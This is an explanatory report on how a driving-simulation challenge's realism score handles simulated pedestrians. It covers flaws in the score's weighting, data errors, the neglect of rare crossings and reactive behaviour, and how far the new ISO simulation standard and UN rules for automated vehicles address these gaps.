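The most heavily weighted map measure, which records whether a road user was outside the driveable area at any time, is almost meaningless for many pedestrians. Someone who starts on the pavement counts as off the road in every future, whether they wait or walk out in front of a car. According to Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, this measure makes up 25% of the total score. The distance to the road edge does change when a pedestrian steps out, but it accounts for no more than 10%.

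Time to collision doesn't measure gap acceptance either. It originally covered only road users following one another, and now covers only vehicles. Chang and colleagues point out that the score also doesn't measure whether pedestrians keep to pavements and crosswalks.

Collisions make up another 25% of the score. Cornelisse took exact copies of collision-free recordings, which scored 0.82, and marked one collision in each of the 32 futures. The score fell to 0.57. Marking collisions at many moments of a single future instead hardly changed the score, because one collision in a future counts as much as ten.

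Errors in the recordings distort the score further. In a sample of 5,000 scenarios, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. The collisions were almost certainly labelling errors, since the data show ordinary driving. A model that copied every path but never collided or left the road scored 0.72, which would have ranked it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

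A higher score therefore doesn't always mean a better traffic model. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, but a worse collision rate than policies trained by self-play. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the realism score as the reward in training. This may improve the traffic, but the model can also learn to exploit the score's flaws, so developers need a different test to check it.

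### Rare crossings

The challenge averages its scores over ordinary traffic, so sudden crossings hardly affect the result. If a pedestrian ran into the road in 45 of the 44,520 test scenarios, or about one in a thousand, a model that scored zero in all 45 would lose less than 0.001 from a total of 0.7855.

Thirty-two futures are also too few to show how often a model produces rare events. If the model gives a pedestrian a 1 in 1,000 chance of dashing out, there is a 97% chance that none of the 32 futures contains a dash.

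The challenge leaves out some dangerous crossings because entrants simulate only the road users who are visible when the simulation begins. A child who appears from behind a parked van 3 seconds later is not part of the test. Montali and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also that the recordings contain few near misses. Some entrants widened the gap by discarding simulated futures with collisions, which removes some of the inattentive people a self-driving car has to cope with.

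Driving software that does well in ordinary traffic can do much worse in rare situations. The InterPlan benchmark alters recorded nuPlan scenes to create eight kinds of rare scenario, including jaywalking pedestrians. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 on ordinary nuPlan scenes but 42 on InterPlan. The policy in *TerraZero*, which was trained with scripted jaywalkers, crashed cars and roadworks, scored 94 on nuPlan and 71 on InterPlan. The InterPlan scores combine all eight kinds of scenario, so they don't show how well either planner handled pedestrians.

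### Whether simulated people react correctly

The challenge also doesn't test how road users respond to unfamiliar driving. Entrants simulate the ego vehicle and earn points for making it drive as it did in the recording, so a model could score well without being tested against a car that brakes 2 seconds earlier than the recorded one did. Montali and colleagues suggest adding driving software that entrants don't control.

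Chang and colleagues came closer to such a test by running 38 planners in three kinds of simulated traffic: log replay, CAT-K and their own model. The planners' scores in log replay correlated less with their scores in the new model than with their scores in CAT-K. The researchers interpret the lower correlation as a sign that the traffic in their model reacts more realistically. But unrealistic reactions would also lower the correlation, and the researchers had no results from real roads to show which traffic gave the more accurate scores.

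Cornelisse recommends measuring gap acceptance, yielding and negotiation directly. For pedestrians, researchers could group encounters by the car's time-to-arrival (TTA) and compare how often people crossed first in the recordings and in the simulation. To reliably distinguish an acceptance rate of 30% from one of 40%, they would need about 350 recorded and 350 simulated encounters in each group. The Leeds researchers who fitted simulated pedestrians to street recordings had only 34 suitable encounters.

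### What developers report

Waymo gives the most detailed public account of how a company with driverless cars on the road judges simulated road users. Its page *Sim Agents* describes simulation as a key part of testing and explains that replayed road users can't respond when Waymo changes its software. Waymo calls a simulator realistic when its scenarios have the same distribution as those on real roads. The page explains the public challenge, but not what Waymo requires of simulated pedestrians before relying on them in its own safety tests.

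Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, contributed to a new international standard for simulation. In Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, Daniel Quirke, Wayve's head of policy for automated vehicles, called simulation central to any credible safety case and said he hoped the standard would expand to cover newer simulation methods. He doesn't mention pedestrians, and neither company's statement compares simulated pedestrians with real ones.

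### The ISO standard

The standard is ISO/PAS 34506:2026, *Qualification of virtual test environments*. ISO can publish a PAS, or "publicly available specification", faster than a full international standard. It published this one on 7 October 2026, and the announcement followed in November. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the work.

According to its published scope (ISO, 2026), the document sets out criteria and procedures for assessing simulators used to evaluate automated driving systems, in open-loop and closed-loop tests. Highways News reports that the assessment covers how the simulator performs, how its developers built it and how testers use it. An earlier ISO description included set-ups that connect real hardware or a whole vehicle to the simulation.

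The published scope doesn't mention the behaviour of pedestrians or other road users. It excludes the validation of individual simulation models, such as sensor and vehicle-dynamics models. A model of pedestrian behaviour seems to belong in the same category, though it isn't listed. An assessor might still examine pedestrians as part of the simulator's overall performance, but the scope doesn't require it.

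The standard supports new United Nations rules for automated vehicles. The UN adopted them on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules require manufacturers to combine evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and to show that their test environments are credible and suitable for the purpose. ISO's procedure can support that evidence but doesn't replace the UN's requirements, so a manufacturer that relies on simulated crossings still has to show that its simulator is suitable for testing them.
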